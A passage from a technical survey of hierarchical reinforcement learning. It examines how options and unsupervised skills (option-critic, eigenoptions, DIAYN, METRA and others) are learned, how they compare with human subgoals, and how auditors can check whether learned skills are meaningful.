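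With the original reward, learned stopping helped with two options, made little difference with four, and hurt with eight. Liu and Jing's explanation is that the stopping rule can block exploration. Suppose a good option gives a reward of 1 three times out of four and a bad one always gives 0.5. If the good option gives no reward on the agent's first two tries, its estimated value is 0. The high-level policy may later select it again, but the stopping rule never ends the bad option because that option's estimated value is still higher. Liu and Jing also give an example in which the same rule keeps the agent from wasting time on a poor option, so the effect depends on the situation.

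Liu and Jing traced the gains from the extra options to a failure inside the options, rather than to duration. They call this failure policy necrosis. An option is necrotic in a cell if its policy there has become fixed on an action that no optimal policy would take.

The original settings make this likely, because they multiply every difference in an action's value by 250 before it affects the policy. Each of the four moves starts with a 25% chance. If the critic's estimate for the first move tried is just 0.008 above average, one update raises that move's probability to about 71%. A difference of 0.032 raises it above 99.9%. The agent then almost never tries the other moves in that cell, so training can't reveal that one of them is better. Early in training the critic has learned almost nothing, so the choice of move is close to arbitrary.

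Liu and Jing measured the damage with the step penalty and a 50% chance of jumping to a random cell. A typical option was stuck on a wrong action in 59.0% of cells when it was the agent's only option and in 59.4% when it was one of eight, so adding options did not improve the individual ones. But the share of cells in which every option was stuck fell from 59.0% with one option to 36.5% with two, 15.5% with four and 3.9% with eight. The average trip length fell from 959.5 steps to 220.5.

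Extra options therefore acted as backups. All eight would have been stuck in about 1.5% of cells if they had failed independently, and in about 59% if they had failed in identical places. The actual figure matches about six independent options. With eight options, the high-level policy still chose a stuck option first in 42.7% of cells where a working one was available.

### One repaired option does the work of eight

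If options were only compensating for stuck cells, unsticking the cells should make the options unnecessary. Liu and Jing tested this by training each agent for 500 episodes and making an exact copy. One of the two continued as before, and the other spent a further 500 episodes taking a random action 10% of the time while an option was running. The researchers then tested both without the random actions, so any difference had to come from what the agents had learned.

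The table gives the results with the original reward, averaged over five levels of slipping and jumping. In this setting a typical option was stuck in about half the cells.

| Number of options | Cells stuck in every option, exploration not restored | Steps to goal, exploration not restored | Steps to goal, exploration restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% | 306.7 | 55.4 |
| 2 | 31.8% | 152.9 | 67.2 |
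| 4 | 14.6% | 79.1 | 69.3 |
| 8 | 3.3% | 56.4 | 60.4 |

A single option with exploration restored did about as well as eight without it, and restoring exploration improved the single option's results for all 350 seeds. With eight options, restoring exploration made the average slightly worse. Once the options worked, having more of them meant each received less training and the high-level policy had more to choose between.

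The result is strong evidence about this algorithm in this grid, but it is less clear how far it extends. The test for stuck cells requires a list of acceptable actions in every state, which researchers can calculate only for small worlds. Liu and Jing also trained neural-network agents, with 50 seeds each, in two continuous versions of the four rooms. Single options failed there too, and two ways of restoring exploration greatly improved them, but Liu and Jing could not count stuck states directly. All the experiments used the same floor plan and the same family of algorithms. Bacon and colleagues' Atari agents had a penalty that discouraged options from settling on one action too early, so the Seaquest options may have suffered less from this problem. The argument against learned stopping applies only to stopping rules trained on reward, and Liu and Jing leave open whether it applies to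 deliberation costs or the termination critic.

### A coloured map can mislead

The study matters to anyone who inspects options by colouring a map or path by which option is running. This is an inference, since Liu and Jing did not test how people read such maps.

An agent in a corridor of six cells, with the goal at the east end, might have two options, A and B, that have both learned to go east. A works in cells 1 to 4 but is stuck facing a wall in cells 5 and 6. B works in cells 3 to 6 but is stuck in cells 1 and 2. A sensible high-level policy will use A at the start and B at the end, and small differences in estimated value will determine which it uses in cells 3 and 4. The map might show A's colour in the western half and B's in the eastern half.

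The two options are copies of the same behaviour with faults in different places, but a person could easily read the map as a division of labour and name them "approach" and "finish". The map records only the high-level policy's choices, not what the other options would have done. The labels might even pass a consistency test, because the boundary could fall in the same place in every run. They would still mislead a supervisor who wanted to stop the agent from finishing. Blocking B would also disable the only policy that works in the last two cells, and retraining A to work there would make B unnecessary.

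### Checks to run on a trained agent

An auditor can start by measuring how long each option runs before it stops. The log should record stops separately from changes of option, because a high-level policy that keeps picking the same option can make a series of one-step calls look like one long skill. An average close to one step indicates that the options have collapsed into single actions, and an average close to the length of the whole run indicates that one option has taken over the task. An average in between doesn't establish that the options are real units, so the auditor still needs to run other checks.

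Next, the auditor should calculate each option's usage share separately for each trained agent, because an average across agents can hide dominant options. Chunduru and Precup found that different options dominated in different training runs of plain option-critic, although each option's share averaged about 25% over ten runs. The dominance showed up in the standard deviations of the shares, which were 0.27 to 0.33, compared with 0.17 to 0.19 for the attention-based version.

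In the third check, forced termination, the auditor trains a matching agent whose options stop after every step, as Liu and Jing did. If it performs as well as the original, the original's performance did not come from its options lasting longer than one step. A variant that needs no retraining forces the finished agent to choose again at every step. This instead tests whether this particular agent now depends on sticking with its choices.

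Finally, the auditor should test how useful each option is by starting it in every state, or in a large sample of states, including those where the high-level policy would never choose it. The auditor records what the option does in each state and whether that is acceptable. Two options that take the same good actions wherever both of them work are probably copies. In a large environment nobody has a list of optimal actions, so the auditor would need a substitute, such as a stronger agent's choices, and any errors in those choices would carry over into the verdict.

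This last check is the most likely to distinguish spare options from specialized ones. In the corridor, B would go east if started in cell 3, just as A does. For the two Seaquest options, the equivalent test would be to start the "up" option when the agent normally runs the "down" option and see whether the submarine still rises.

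## Compare subgoals found on a map with those people choose

Some methods ignore reward and build options from a graph, which is a network of states linked by the task's actions. The graph works like a map, although not every state is a place. In a puzzle, each arrangement of the pieces is a state. Some features of these maps, such as doorways, also stand out to people. Psychologists have compared the subgoals that theories and algorithms pick on small maps with the ones people choose.

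### Two rooms and a door

Many algorithms look for bottlenecks, which are states that connect regions with few other links between them. A common measure is betweenness centrality, which gives a state one point for each pair of other states whose only shortest path runs through it. If a pair has several equally short paths, the state gets the fraction of those paths that run through it.

A small example map has two rooms of three cells each, joined by a door cell. Cells in the same room are all adjacent, and the door is adjacent to all six. A cell's betweenness here is the number of shortest paths between other cells that pass through it. Nine pairs have one cell in each room, and the shortest path between each pair runs through the door, so the door's betweenness is 9. All other pairs are adjacent, so every other cell's betweenness is 0. An algorithm that selects peaks in betweenness will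 make the door a subgoal, with an option that takes the agent there and stops.

If a second door touches all six cells but not the first door, each of the nine pairs has two equally short paths, so each door scores 4.5. A person may still think of both doors as a single "way through". Each room cell now scores 1/6, because the shortest path from one door to the other can run through any of the six. With six doors, each door scores only 1.5 and each room cell scores 2.5, so the algorithm would no longer choose a door.

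### Options that pass the door without stopping

The eigenoptions of Machado and colleagues come from the same kind of graph but don't target bottlenecks. The calculation uses a matrix called the graph Laplacian, which in its simplest form is L = D − A. A contains a 1 for each pair of linked states and a 0 for every other pair. D contains the number of links each state has, along its diagonal. An eigenvector of L is a list of numbers e, one for each state, that the matrix only rescales:

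Le = λe

When λ is small, linked states have similar numbers, so e changes gradually across the map. Each eigenvector then supplies a reward for moving from state s to state s′:

r(s, s′) = e(s′) − e(s)

The option moves the agent towards higher numbers and stops when it can gain no more.

In the map with one door, the smallest λ is 0, and its eigenvector gives every cell the same number, so there is no reward. The eigenvector for the next λ, 1, gives 1 to each cell in the left room, 0 to the door and −1 to each cell in the right room. An agent in the right room gains 1 by stepping into the door and another 1 by stepping into the left room, where the option stops. Reversing the signs gives a second option that goes the other way. Both pass through the door without stopping. The only eigenvector that yields an option ending at the door has the largest λ, 7, and the method gives priority to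 small values. Machado and colleagues use a rescaled Laplacian, but it gives the same first pair of options here.

A person could read that pair as "go to the other room". The first eigenoptions on larger maps are also easy to describe, because they lead to the corners of an open space or along a corridor. Later eigenvectors rise and fall more often across the map, so their options tend to be shorter and can have several stopping places.

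Machado and colleagues wanted options that help an agent explore. In the four rooms, adding only doorway options made a randomly moving agent take longer to travel between two random cells, because it kept returning to the doorways. In *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy* (2014), Solway, Diuk and colleagues instead had an agent learn the shortest route to a fixed goal. Doorway options sped up learning, while options that led to corners made learning slower than it was with no options. So a subgoal that people recognise may help with one task and hinder another.

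### Rooms and pieces of rooms

Evans and Şimşek, in *Creating Multi-Level Skill Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning*, look for regions instead of single states. They divide the map into clusters that maximise a score called modularity:

Σᵢ (eᵢᵢ − ρaᵢ²)

Here eᵢᵢ is the share of all links with both ends in cluster i, and aᵢ is the share with at least one end there. The first term rewards keeping links inside clusters, and the second penalises large clusters. The resolution parameter ρ sets the balance between them.

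The algorithm starts with every state in its own cluster and moves states into neighbouring clusters as long as the score improves. It then treats each cluster as a single point and repeats the process, producing several levels of increasingly large clusters. At each level, an option takes the agent from any state in one cluster into a neighbouring cluster. This method handles extra doors better because one option can cover moving between the two rooms through any door, as long as the rooms stay in separate clusters.

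In the four-room map, this produced four levels. The first and second levels split rooms into smaller pieces, the third made each room a cluster, and the fourth joined two of the rooms. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between poles without putting a larger disk on a smaller one, the top-level options moved the largest disk and the next level moved the second largest. Evans and Şimşek write that the hierarchies closely match human intuition, but this is their own judgement and they tested no participants.

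Evans and Şimşek dropped the first level of the four-room hierarchy because its clusters were so small, which left the agent with options at the second, third and fourth levels. Someone who showed only the third level would report a perfect match with rooms and leave out the other two. The levels depend on ρ. In the Tower of Hanoi, a value of 10 gave a single level of three-state clusters, and a second level appeared when ρ fell to 3.3. The levels also change as the agent explores. In one test, the hierarchy had two levels after the agent had visited 30 states, three after 60 and five once it had observed every possible transition. Names that a person gave to the early options might therefore not fit the later ones.

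### Where people put the bus stop

Solway and colleagues define the best hierarchy for a map as the one that lets an agent find the solution to a random task in the fewest trial-and-error attempts on average. They prove that this hierarchy also gives the shortest description of all the solutions. On maps with a clear bottleneck, the best hierarchy usually divides the map there.

In their first experiment, 40 people learned the layout of a ten-location town by practising which three locations were next to each one. They never saw a map. The town consisted of two groups of five locations joined by a single link. The researchers then asked people to place a bus stop that they could travel to from anywhere while making deliveries. People chose the two locations at the ends of the link 4.4 times as often as the others, after adjusting for chance.

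Two further experiments used another town and didn't mention a bus stop, since bus stops might be a special case. When ten people were asked to name a single location on the shortest route between two others, they strongly tended to name the bottleneck. Another 21 people judged whether a given location was on the shortest route, and answered faster when it was the bottleneck. In the last experiment, 35 people solved Tower of Hanoi problems that had two equally short solutions. Seventeen mostly chose the solution that crossed fewer boundaries between the theory's regions, and seven mostly chose the other.

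These maps had obvious bottlenecks, on which most theories agree. The bus-stop question may also measure something other than subgoals. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Resource-rational Task Decomposition to Minimize Planning Costs*, applied a model that chooses subgoals to reduce the computation needed for planning. According to the model, no subgoal would help on the bus-stop map. The researchers suggest that people may choose a bus stop differently from how they break up a task.

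### Same map, different clusters

People's subgoals also depend on the tasks they have done before. Tomov, Yagati and colleagues (2020), in *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning*, asked 87 people to travel around a subway with ten stations in a ring. Every station on a ring has the same betweenness, so betweenness can't be used to choose a subgoal there. But the training trips often went from station 1 to 3, from 4 to 6 and from 10 to 7, and the researchers expected this to make people group the stations on each of these trips together.

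The researchers then asked people to travel from station 6 to station 1. Both routes take five steps, but the one through station 5 crosses one boundary between the expected groups and the one through station 7 crosses two. Of the 87 people, 58 set off towards station 5. In a second experiment, the researchers removed station 10, which made the route through station 7 shorter, but 53 of 78 people with similar training still set off towards station 5.

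The effect was weaker when people could see the whole map. After this training, 52 of 119 people set off the longer way, compared with about a quarter of two control groups that had trained on random trips. Rewards also had a small effect. When the stations in each group always paid the same amount, 102 of 174 people chose the route that crossed fewer groups.

An algorithm that uses only the links would find the same subgoals after any of these training schedules. So researchers should give people and agents the same tasks when comparing their subgoals. They could also weight betweenness by how often each trip occurs. With this weighting, the door in the two-room example would score 0 if nobody ever needed to change rooms.

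### How well betweenness predicts people

The largest comparison is *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2022). To avoid choosing maps that favour one theory, it drew 30 graphs at random from the eight-state graphs that had enough long trips for the experiment. Each of 806 people learned one graph by making 60 trips. During a trip they saw only the links from their current location. Between some trips they saw all the links, with the locations arranged randomly in a circle so that distance on the screen gave no clue to distance on the graph.

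The researchers then asked three kinds of question. For ten trips, people chose a location they would visit along the way (the implicit question) and, later, the location they would set as a subgoal (the explicit question). Finally, they chose one location for instant teleportation.

The study compared three normative accounts, or theories of how people should divide a task. Solway and colleagues proposed one, and Tomov and colleagues proposed another, which infers hidden clusters. The third was the researchers' own planning-cost model, which favours subgoals that keep both the number of steps and the time spent searching for a route low. The researchers also tested simple heuristics, including betweenness.

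The table shows, in rounded figures, how much each theory improved on the assumption that people choose at random. Higher numbers are better. People answered the teleportation question only once, so the last column can't be compared with the others.

| Theory | Explicit question | Implicit question | Teleportation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betweenness | 5,600 | 4,700 | 310 |
| Planning cost (best version) | 5,200 | 3,900 | 160 |
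| Shortest description of solutions | 3,900 | 3,100 | 110 |
| Hidden clusters | 3,700 | 3,100 | 100 |
| Number of neighbours | 2,500 | 1,900 | 120 |
| Cut based on the Laplacian | 1,500 | 1,200 | 1 |

Betweenness fitted best on every question, and the planning-cost model fitted best among the normative accounts. The comparison is a little unfair to the theories of Solway and Tomov, which predict regions, because the researchers had to decide how to turn those regions into single locations.

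The table ranks the theories but doesn't show how often betweenness predicted people's choices correctly. The betweenness coefficient for the explicit question, 0.86, is a better measure of how strongly the two were related. A typical person was about 2.4 times as likely to choose a location one standard deviation above average on the logarithm of betweenness as to choose an average location. That is a clear preference, but it still allows for many other choices. People also differed from one another, as they do about where events begin. The average correlation between one person's choices and the overall choices for the same graph was 0.71 for the explicit question, 0.63 for the implicit one and 0.37 for teleportation.

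The subgoals people named were linked even more weakly to the routes they took. The researchers looked at trips people had made before being asked about subgoals, using only trips with several equally short routes. People had passed through the subgoal they later named 75.3% of the time, compared with the 70.5% expected if they had chosen among the shortest routes at random. The delay between the trip and the question may have weakened the link, but knowing which subgoal someone names helps only a little in predicting their route.

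The study did not test eigenoptions, but the method in the last row of the table divides the map using the same eigenvector from which Machado and colleagues build their first pair of options. This method fitted worst, and its coefficients for the explicit and implicit questions were slightly negative, so people tended to avoid the states it favoured. This result doesn't show how well eigenoptions match people's choices, because eigenoptions lead to the extremes of that eigenvector rather than to where the method divides the map. Machado and colleagues compared their options with doorway options and random movement, not with people's choices.

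### Familiar preferences without familiar subgoals

A system can favour the same states as people without using them as subgoals. In *Learning to Decompose*, Li and McClelland (2025) trained neural networks to predict shortest paths on the same 30 graphs and on 50 larger ones with 15 states each. When several paths were equally short, the networks showed a small but consistent preference for those through states with high betweenness, even though each path had appeared equally often in training. Networks trained on random walks did not develop this preference.

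One type of network could fill in the states in the middle of a path in any order, so the researchers could treat the first state it filled in as its subgoal. On the larger graphs, these subgoals did not match the ones people preferred. The network tended to fill in low-betweenness states at the start or end of the process and high-betweenness states midway through. Someone who saw only the finished paths might have concluded that the network planned through the same landmarks as people.

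People also organise plans around things that aren't landmarks. In *Exploring the hierarchical structure of human plans via program generation*, Correa, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) asked people to write programs for a robot that had to switch on all the lights in a grid. Participants could define subroutines and earned more for shorter programs. The analysis included 171 people with little or no programming experience.

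On one task, 59 people wrote a program that used the subroutine "walk, walk, walk, switch on light" three times. Only one person wrote a program that used a different subroutine twice. Both programs had 13 instructions, but the popular one made the robot take 18 steps instead of 15. People seem to have liked reusing a subroutine even when it made the program no shorter and the route longer. The researchers edited about half of all the programs before analysing them, sometimes by inserting a subroutine wherever it would fit, so the results may overstate how consistently people reuse subroutines.

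A map of states doesn't show this kind of repetition directly. Each time the robot runs the subroutine, it is in a different place with different lights on, so the three runs follow separate paths on the map. An algorithm that looks for important states might therefore find three subgoals, or none, where a person sees one skill.

### From choosing a state to inspecting an option

People in these experiments chose locations, judged or took routes, or wrote programs. None of them watched an agent carry out an option and tried to predict what it would do. So the experiments are evidence that people recognise some of the subgoals that algorithms find, but only indirect evidence that people could inspect the options.

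On a small map, anyone who knows the layout can predict the route of a bottleneck option that always takes the shortest path to the door, except where paths tie. But if the agent has learned the option's policy, the option may get stuck along the way, as the options trained on reward did, so somebody must test it. Recognising the subgoal also doesn't guarantee control over the agent. Blocking the option for one door won't keep the agent out of the next room if there is another door, or if it can still walk there with primitive actions, which Evans and Şimşek left available to all their agents.

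Size is a bigger obstacle. People in these studies worked with maps of about ten states, while Evans and Şimşek built hierarchies for an office building with about a million states. They kept levels whose clusters averaged at least four states, so a single level could have up to 250,000 clusters, too many for anyone to inspect. A person could inspect the top level, but would then have to trust that the lower-level options it calls do what they should.

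In many tasks, the states are also too detailed to match the way people think. In the game described earlier, the agent must make a wooden pickaxe before a stone one, and a person would probably name making the wooden pickaxe as a subgoal. But the agent can make it in many places, with different trees already felled, and the graph has a separate state for each combination. The paths are therefore spread across many states, and there may be none with a high betweenness score.

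Merging all the states in which the agent has just made a wooden pickaxe would restore the single door. Evans and Şimşek suggest building the graph from merged states like these, using a representation the agent has learned. But if a person decides which states to merge, that decision will account for some of the match between the agent's subgoals and human ones. If the agent decides, people need to understand its merged states before they can interpret a subgoal on the map.

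## Examine skills learned by being different from one another

Some methods discover skills by training an agent's skills to be easy to tell apart, without using a task reward or a map. The best known is DIAYN (*Diversity is All You Need*). These methods produce no subgoals to compare with human ones, so an auditor has to ask what kinds of difference the training rewards and whether people would care about them.

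### A reward for being easy to identify

Suppose an observer sees one state from a run and has to guess which skill code z the agent is following. Eysenbach and colleagues want this guess to be easy. Mutual information measures how much the state S helps the observer to guess the code Z:

I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S)

H(Z) is the observer's uncertainty about the code before seeing the state, and H(Z|S) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference, H(Z) − H(Z|S), equals the average of log p(z|s) − log p(z) over the states that the skills visit, where p(z) is the probability of drawing code z and p(z|s) is the probability that z is running, given state s.

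Computing p(z|s) exactly would require a sum over every state and skill, so DIAYN trains the discriminator q(z|s) to estimate it. An imperfect estimate can only lower the average, so raising the version with q in it pushes up a guaranteed minimum for the mutual information. This gives DIAYN's reward, described earlier:

log q(z|s) − log p(z)

With eight equally likely skills, p(z) is 1/8. If the discriminator gives the right code a probability of 1/2, the reward is log 4, or about 1.39. If it gives the right code a probability of 1, the reward is log 8, or about 2.08, which is the maximum. Eight gaits would reach this maximum, but so would eight ways of standing still, with one knee bent at 10 degrees, 20 degrees and so on up to 80, as long as the discriminator can distinguish the angles.

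Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge this problem, so they also reward random action. If the knee wobbles by 15 degrees as a result, neighbouring postures overlap, and the skills need postures that are further apart to remain recognisable. But this doesn't directly favour gaits.

In simple grids, the ideal solution provably divides the cells equally among the skills, and each skill spends equal time in every cell of its share. In a square room with two skills, dividing the room into left and right halves scores as well as dividing it into top and bottom. If the left half were a kitchen and the right half a workshop, a person would find only the left-right division natural.

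### The numbers on the skills are arbitrary

Suppose training ends with code 3 for hopping and code 7 for falling over. Swapping the two numbers in both the policy and the discriminator leaves every reward the same, because all the codes were equally likely. Eight skills can be numbered in 8! = 40,320 ways, and all of them score equally on the objective. When the codes are pairs of numbers drawn from a standard bell curve, rotating them all by the same angle also leaves the rewards the same, so there are infinitely many equivalent labellings.

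A skill's code can change meaning between agents, so if the developers retrain the agent, someone has to watch every skill again to learn what its code does, even if the new agent has learned the same eight behaviours. Global matching exposes the same problem in labels that change meaning between runs.

### Why training often settles for poses

Ant is a simulated four-legged robot that researchers often use to test these methods. Eysenbach and colleagues reported that Ant trained with DIAYN learned to jump and to walk in curves, but never in a straight line. Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, trained Ant using DIAYN with continuous codes, and it learned only to strike poses on the spot. Park, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, used 16 separate codes and also got only poses. So an auditor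 can't tell from the name of the method which kind of skill an agent has learned.

Poses are easier to learn than gaits, and DIAYN's reward also discourages exploration, as Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) explain in *Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance*. The discriminator is confident in familiar states, where the reward is close to its maximum, but it has little data on new ones, so the agent usually earns less by exploring. In their tests, DIAYN's skills reached all 100 squares of an empty maze but only about 52 in a maze with a bottleneck. Their own method finds the skill that ends closest to unexplored territory and rewards less distinct skills for imitating it. Its skills reached about 86 squares in the bottleneck maze. The guidance comes from another learned skill rather than from a person, so it extends the skills' reach without making them more meaningful.

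### Rewarding distance

The method that Park and colleagues proposed in 2022, known as LSD, rewards skills for changing the state a lot. A learned function φ gives each state a position in a small space, and the code z is a direction in that space. Each step from s to s′ earns

(φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z, subject to ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all states x and y

The constraint prevents φ from inflating small differences. The rewards for a run add up to the total movement of φ in the direction z. With a code of length 1, a run that changes the state by 0.3 units can earn a total reward of at most 0.3, while one that changes it by 30 units can earn up to 30. Under DIAYN's reward, the two runs could earn the same reward at each step.

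But straight-line distance depends on how the state is recorded. In camera images, a change in lighting can alter more pixels than a step forward. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, instead measure distance as the smallest number of steps needed to get from one state to another, so the constraint is that φ can move by at most 1 per step. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that a version of this objective is equivalent to principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding the directions in which data vary most. METRA's skills therefore follow the directions in which the environment takes the most steps to cross.

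For a walking robot on a large floor, crossing the floor takes much longer than changing the pose of a leg, so a two-number code comes to work like a compass bearing. People can easily read compass bearings, but the objective would equally reward slow changes that are hard to interpret. In a very small room, for example, it might favour skills that charge and drain a battery.

Rewarding distance can also favor the wrong part of the scene. In FetchPush, a simulated robot arm stands at a table with an object on it. Given the full state, DIAYN and LSD learned to move the gripper in many directions and ignored the object. Park and colleagues tested them against CSD, which measures how unusual a change is under the agent's current skills. Suppose the gripper typically moves 5 cm per step and the object 0.5 cm. CSD divides each change by the typical amount and squares the result, so a 1 cm movement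 counts as 0.04 for the gripper and 4 for the object. CSD learned to push the object in many directions. As the agent masters a change, it becomes less unusual and its reward falls, so training moves on to something harder. In a simulated kitchen, training moved on from a sliding cabinet to a kettle and a microwave.

A person would probably also say that pushing an object is more of a skill than waving an arm over it, so in this case difficulty is a good guide to what people care about. But balancing the object on its edge might be even harder, and few people would want that skill.

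IBOL, from Kim, Park and Kim (2021), in *Unsupervised Skill Discovery with Bottleneck Option Learning*, limits what the code may contain. The researchers first train a low-level controller to move the robot's state in whatever direction it receives as a command. They then learn codes by maximising the average over time of

I(Z; Gₜ|Sₜ) − β I(Z; S₀, …, S_T)

where Gₜ is the command at time t and β sets the balance between the terms. The first term rewards codes that reveal which commands produced the run, and the second penalises codes for retaining other details of the run. In plots of Ant's paths, similar codes lead in similar directions, and the researchers describe the skills as easier to interpret.

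### What a proof can recover

LSD, METRA and CSD all learn a function φ. If φ captured the true state of the world, an auditor would at least know what kind of space the codes point in. Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning* that φ can capture the true state in a related method, Contrastive Successor Features. This method uses the same reward as LSD but trains φ to help a classifier pick out the right code. The agent receives an observation o, such as a camera image, and the true state s is a list of d numbers.

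The proof assumes that every step changes the true state by a vector of length 1, and that:

1. There are finitely many skill codes, each of length 1, and any point in d-dimensional space is a weighted sum of them with weights that add up to 1.
2. Under skill z, the change s′ − s follows a von Mises–Fisher distribution, a bell curve on a sphere, centred on z. Its density is proportional to exp(κ z · (s′ − s)), where κ sets how concentrated it is.
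3. Across all skills together, the changes are spread evenly over the sphere.
4. Each change belongs to one skill, so an ideal discriminator can always name the skill.
5. The classifier scores each code by (φ(o′) − φ(o)) · z, uses the method's contrastive loss, and is flexible enough to reach the best possible value of that loss.
6. A continuous function turns states into observations and never gives two states the same observation.

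Under these assumptions, φ(o) = As for some fixed matrix A, so training recovers the true state s up to a linear transformation. The learned features may still be hard to interpret. If the true state consists of forward position x and height h, the features might be 2x + h and x − h. Together they determine the state, but a person would be unlikely to name either feature.

The link between a skill's code and its behaviour is a premise of the proof, not a result, because assumption 2 already centres each skill's effect on its code. Some of the assumptions are also hard to satisfy. One requires the state to change by the same amount at every step, which is true of few robots. Assumption 2 gives every change some chance of occurring under every skill, which is hard to reconcile with assumption 4. Reizinger and colleagues support assumptions 2 and 3 with measurements of the learned features,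 but the assumptions are about the true state.

They tested the result in simulators, where they knew the true state and could check how well a linear map recovered it. The fit was strong for three robots that observed their state directly. When one of the three used camera images instead, the fit was still strong for the features but only moderate for the changes between them. Training with too few skills made the fit worse. The theorem also requires φ to have at least as many dimensions as the true state. METRA used two dimensions for Ant, which are easy for a person to plot, but the theorem doesn't cover this case because Ant's state has 29.

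DIAYN rewards random action, but the analysis also shows that skills can become too random. If every skill acts completely at random, they all behave alike and nobody can tell them apart.

### Which evidence is a picture

Papers on these methods combine two kinds of evidence. The table separates them.

| Method | Pictures, videos and the researchers' descriptions | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| DIAYN | A simulated cheetah running, flipping and falling over | Speed of learning when training on a task starts from a skill |
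| LSD | 16 Ant skills, sorted by the researchers into five for locomotion, six for rotation, three for posing and two for flipping | Squares of floor visited; scores on goal-reaching tasks |
| METRA | Robots running in different directions, learned from camera images | Distance or floor area covered; scores on goal-reaching tasks |
| CSD | Coloured paths of the object on the table | Squares of table the object visits; kitchen tasks completed |
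| IBOL | Orderly fans of Ant's paths, coloured by code | How much the code reveals about the final position; how little its two numbers overlap |

The skill names all come from the first column. None of these papers reports asking people outside the research team to name the skills or to predict what an agent would do under a given code. The measurements cover how far the skills reach and how useful they are, so they don't rule out skills that nobody could describe.

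Kim and colleagues left out a standard measure of interpretability, which compares learned factors with the true ones, because they argue that no method can be expected to score well on it without supervision. For example, if data points are spread evenly over a disc, any pair of perpendicular axes describes them equally well, so the data give no reason to prefer the pair a person would use.

CSD's kitchen result comes closer to human concepts because people defined the 13 tasks, such as opening a microwave. On average, CSD completed ten of them, DIAYN four and LSD two. But the researchers ran 50 trials with random codes and counted a task as learned if any trial completed it. Opening the microwave once by accident would count, so the result doesn't show that any code reliably opens it.

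METRA offers the best evidence that an operator can control the agent through its codes. To send the agent from state s to goal g, the operator computes φ(g) − φ(s), scales it to length 1 and uses it as the code. With no further training, this outperformed the three other methods on all five goal-reaching tasks that Park and colleagues tried. An operator could direct the agent this way without understanding any of the codes, but would need to understand them to read a log of them.

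An auditor can run each code many times from many starting states, show people some of the runs, and ask them to predict the others. Each run should last as long as the controller uses a code at a time in practice. Training holds one code for a whole run, but the controller in CSD's kitchen switched codes every ten steps, and a name that fits a whole run may not fit ten steps from the middle of it.

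### Adding human judgement to the reward

*Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2025) adds human preferences to a distance-based reward. A judge picks the better of two stretches of behaviour, and a network learns a score that predicts these choices. The agent's reward is the distance-based reward plus α times this score, so a larger α gives the judge's preferences more weight relative to diversity.

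In most of their experiments, a program did the judging. One test used a round room with four hazardous areas, which LSD's skills did not avoid. The new skills avoided the hazards and still covered much of the room. The researchers then trained a controller to reach random goals with these skills, without giving it any information about the hazards. It reached 98.5% of the goals at an average safety cost of 6.7, compared with 99.5% and 12.0 for LSD. The controller chose a new skill at every step, which makes the skills more like primitive actions, much like what happens when reward-trained options collapse.

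Preferences show which behaviour is better, but not what the behaviour is, so somebody must still inspect the codes of the safe skills. In a later paper, *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026) ask the judge to label behaviours instead. The judge watches a clip and either assigns it to a category, such as running, or marks it as irrelevant. A classifier learns to predict these labels. Part of each skill code then specifies a category, and the agent gets more reward when the classifier assigns its behaviour to that category.

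This limits how freely the skills can be renumbered. An agent that runs when the code specifies jumping loses reward, so that part of the code has a meaning before anybody inspects it. The rest of the code is still arbitrary and selects, for example, among different ways of running.

Asking for labels is also more efficient than asking for comparisons when there are many categories. Suppose half of all clips are irrelevant and the rest are divided evenly among four categories. A label is then relevant 50% of the time. By the researchers' formula, a comparison aimed at one category is informative only if the first clip belongs to it and the second doesn't, which happens about 11% of the time (1/8 × 7/8). With 16 categories, that falls to 3%, while labels are still relevant 50% of the time.

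The same paper gives rare evidence of how often an agent's behaviour falls into categories that people chose in advance. The researchers took four categories from standard tasks for each of four simulated robots. Their method normally selects clips that the classifier rates as relevant. When they selected clips at random instead, most were irrelevant, and for two of the robots only 15% and 2% of the labels fell into any of the four categories. A program supplied these labels, and an irrelevant clip may still show something a person could name, such as falling over. Even so, the figures suggest that an agent can produce much behaviour that people did not ask for.

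That program derived its labels from task rewards. To compare them with human labels, the researchers labelled 400 clips themselves in about 20 minutes. The clips came from a flat, circular world in which the four categories were regions to travel to. The two sets of labels disagreed 30% of the time. The researchers attribute this mainly to the program rejecting paths that ended just outside a region, which people often accepted. The skills learned from the two sets looked similar, though this is again a judgement from pictures. Because the 30% measures disagreement between people and a program about places, it doesn't show how often two people would agree on whether a robot is walking or running.

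Language models can also guide discovery toward skills that people find meaningful. Hussonnois and colleagues describe methods that do this with a prompt written before training, but object that such guidance can't adapt to situations nobody foresaw. CSD's general framework accepts any non-negative measure of distance, so in principle a language model's rating of how different two situations are could replace physical distance. Eight postures that the model described in the same words would then receive almost no reward. The skills would differ in ways that people can put into words, but only as far as the model's descriptions were accurate.

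### Does this still count as discovery?

When people supply the categories, the agent discovers only how to perform them. Hussonnois and colleagues acknowledge that their method learns only skills that are meaningful to humans, but consider this desirable when the aim is aligned behaviour. They argue that unguided methods often learn unsafe or irrelevant behaviour, while people can easily sort actions into everyday categories. Their labelling screen lets the judge add categories after seeing something new, up to a preset limit, so the agent's behaviour can partly shape the categories.

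This is a good argument for using the method, but if an agent learns to run because a judge rewarded running, the match is not evidence that learning systems arrive at human concepts on their own.

Less obvious human choices also shape the supposedly unguided methods. Researchers often give DIAYN's discriminator only the robot's position on the floor, so the robot can't earn reward by adopting different poses. The METRA researchers coloured the floor so that the robot could infer its location from camera images. LSD moved objects in its original paper, where the researchers restricted its objective to the object, but not in the CSD comparison, which didn't use that restriction. An auditor should therefore list the features, distances and categories that people chose, and check whether the skills still match human concepts when those choices change.

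## Score skills cut from recorded behaviour

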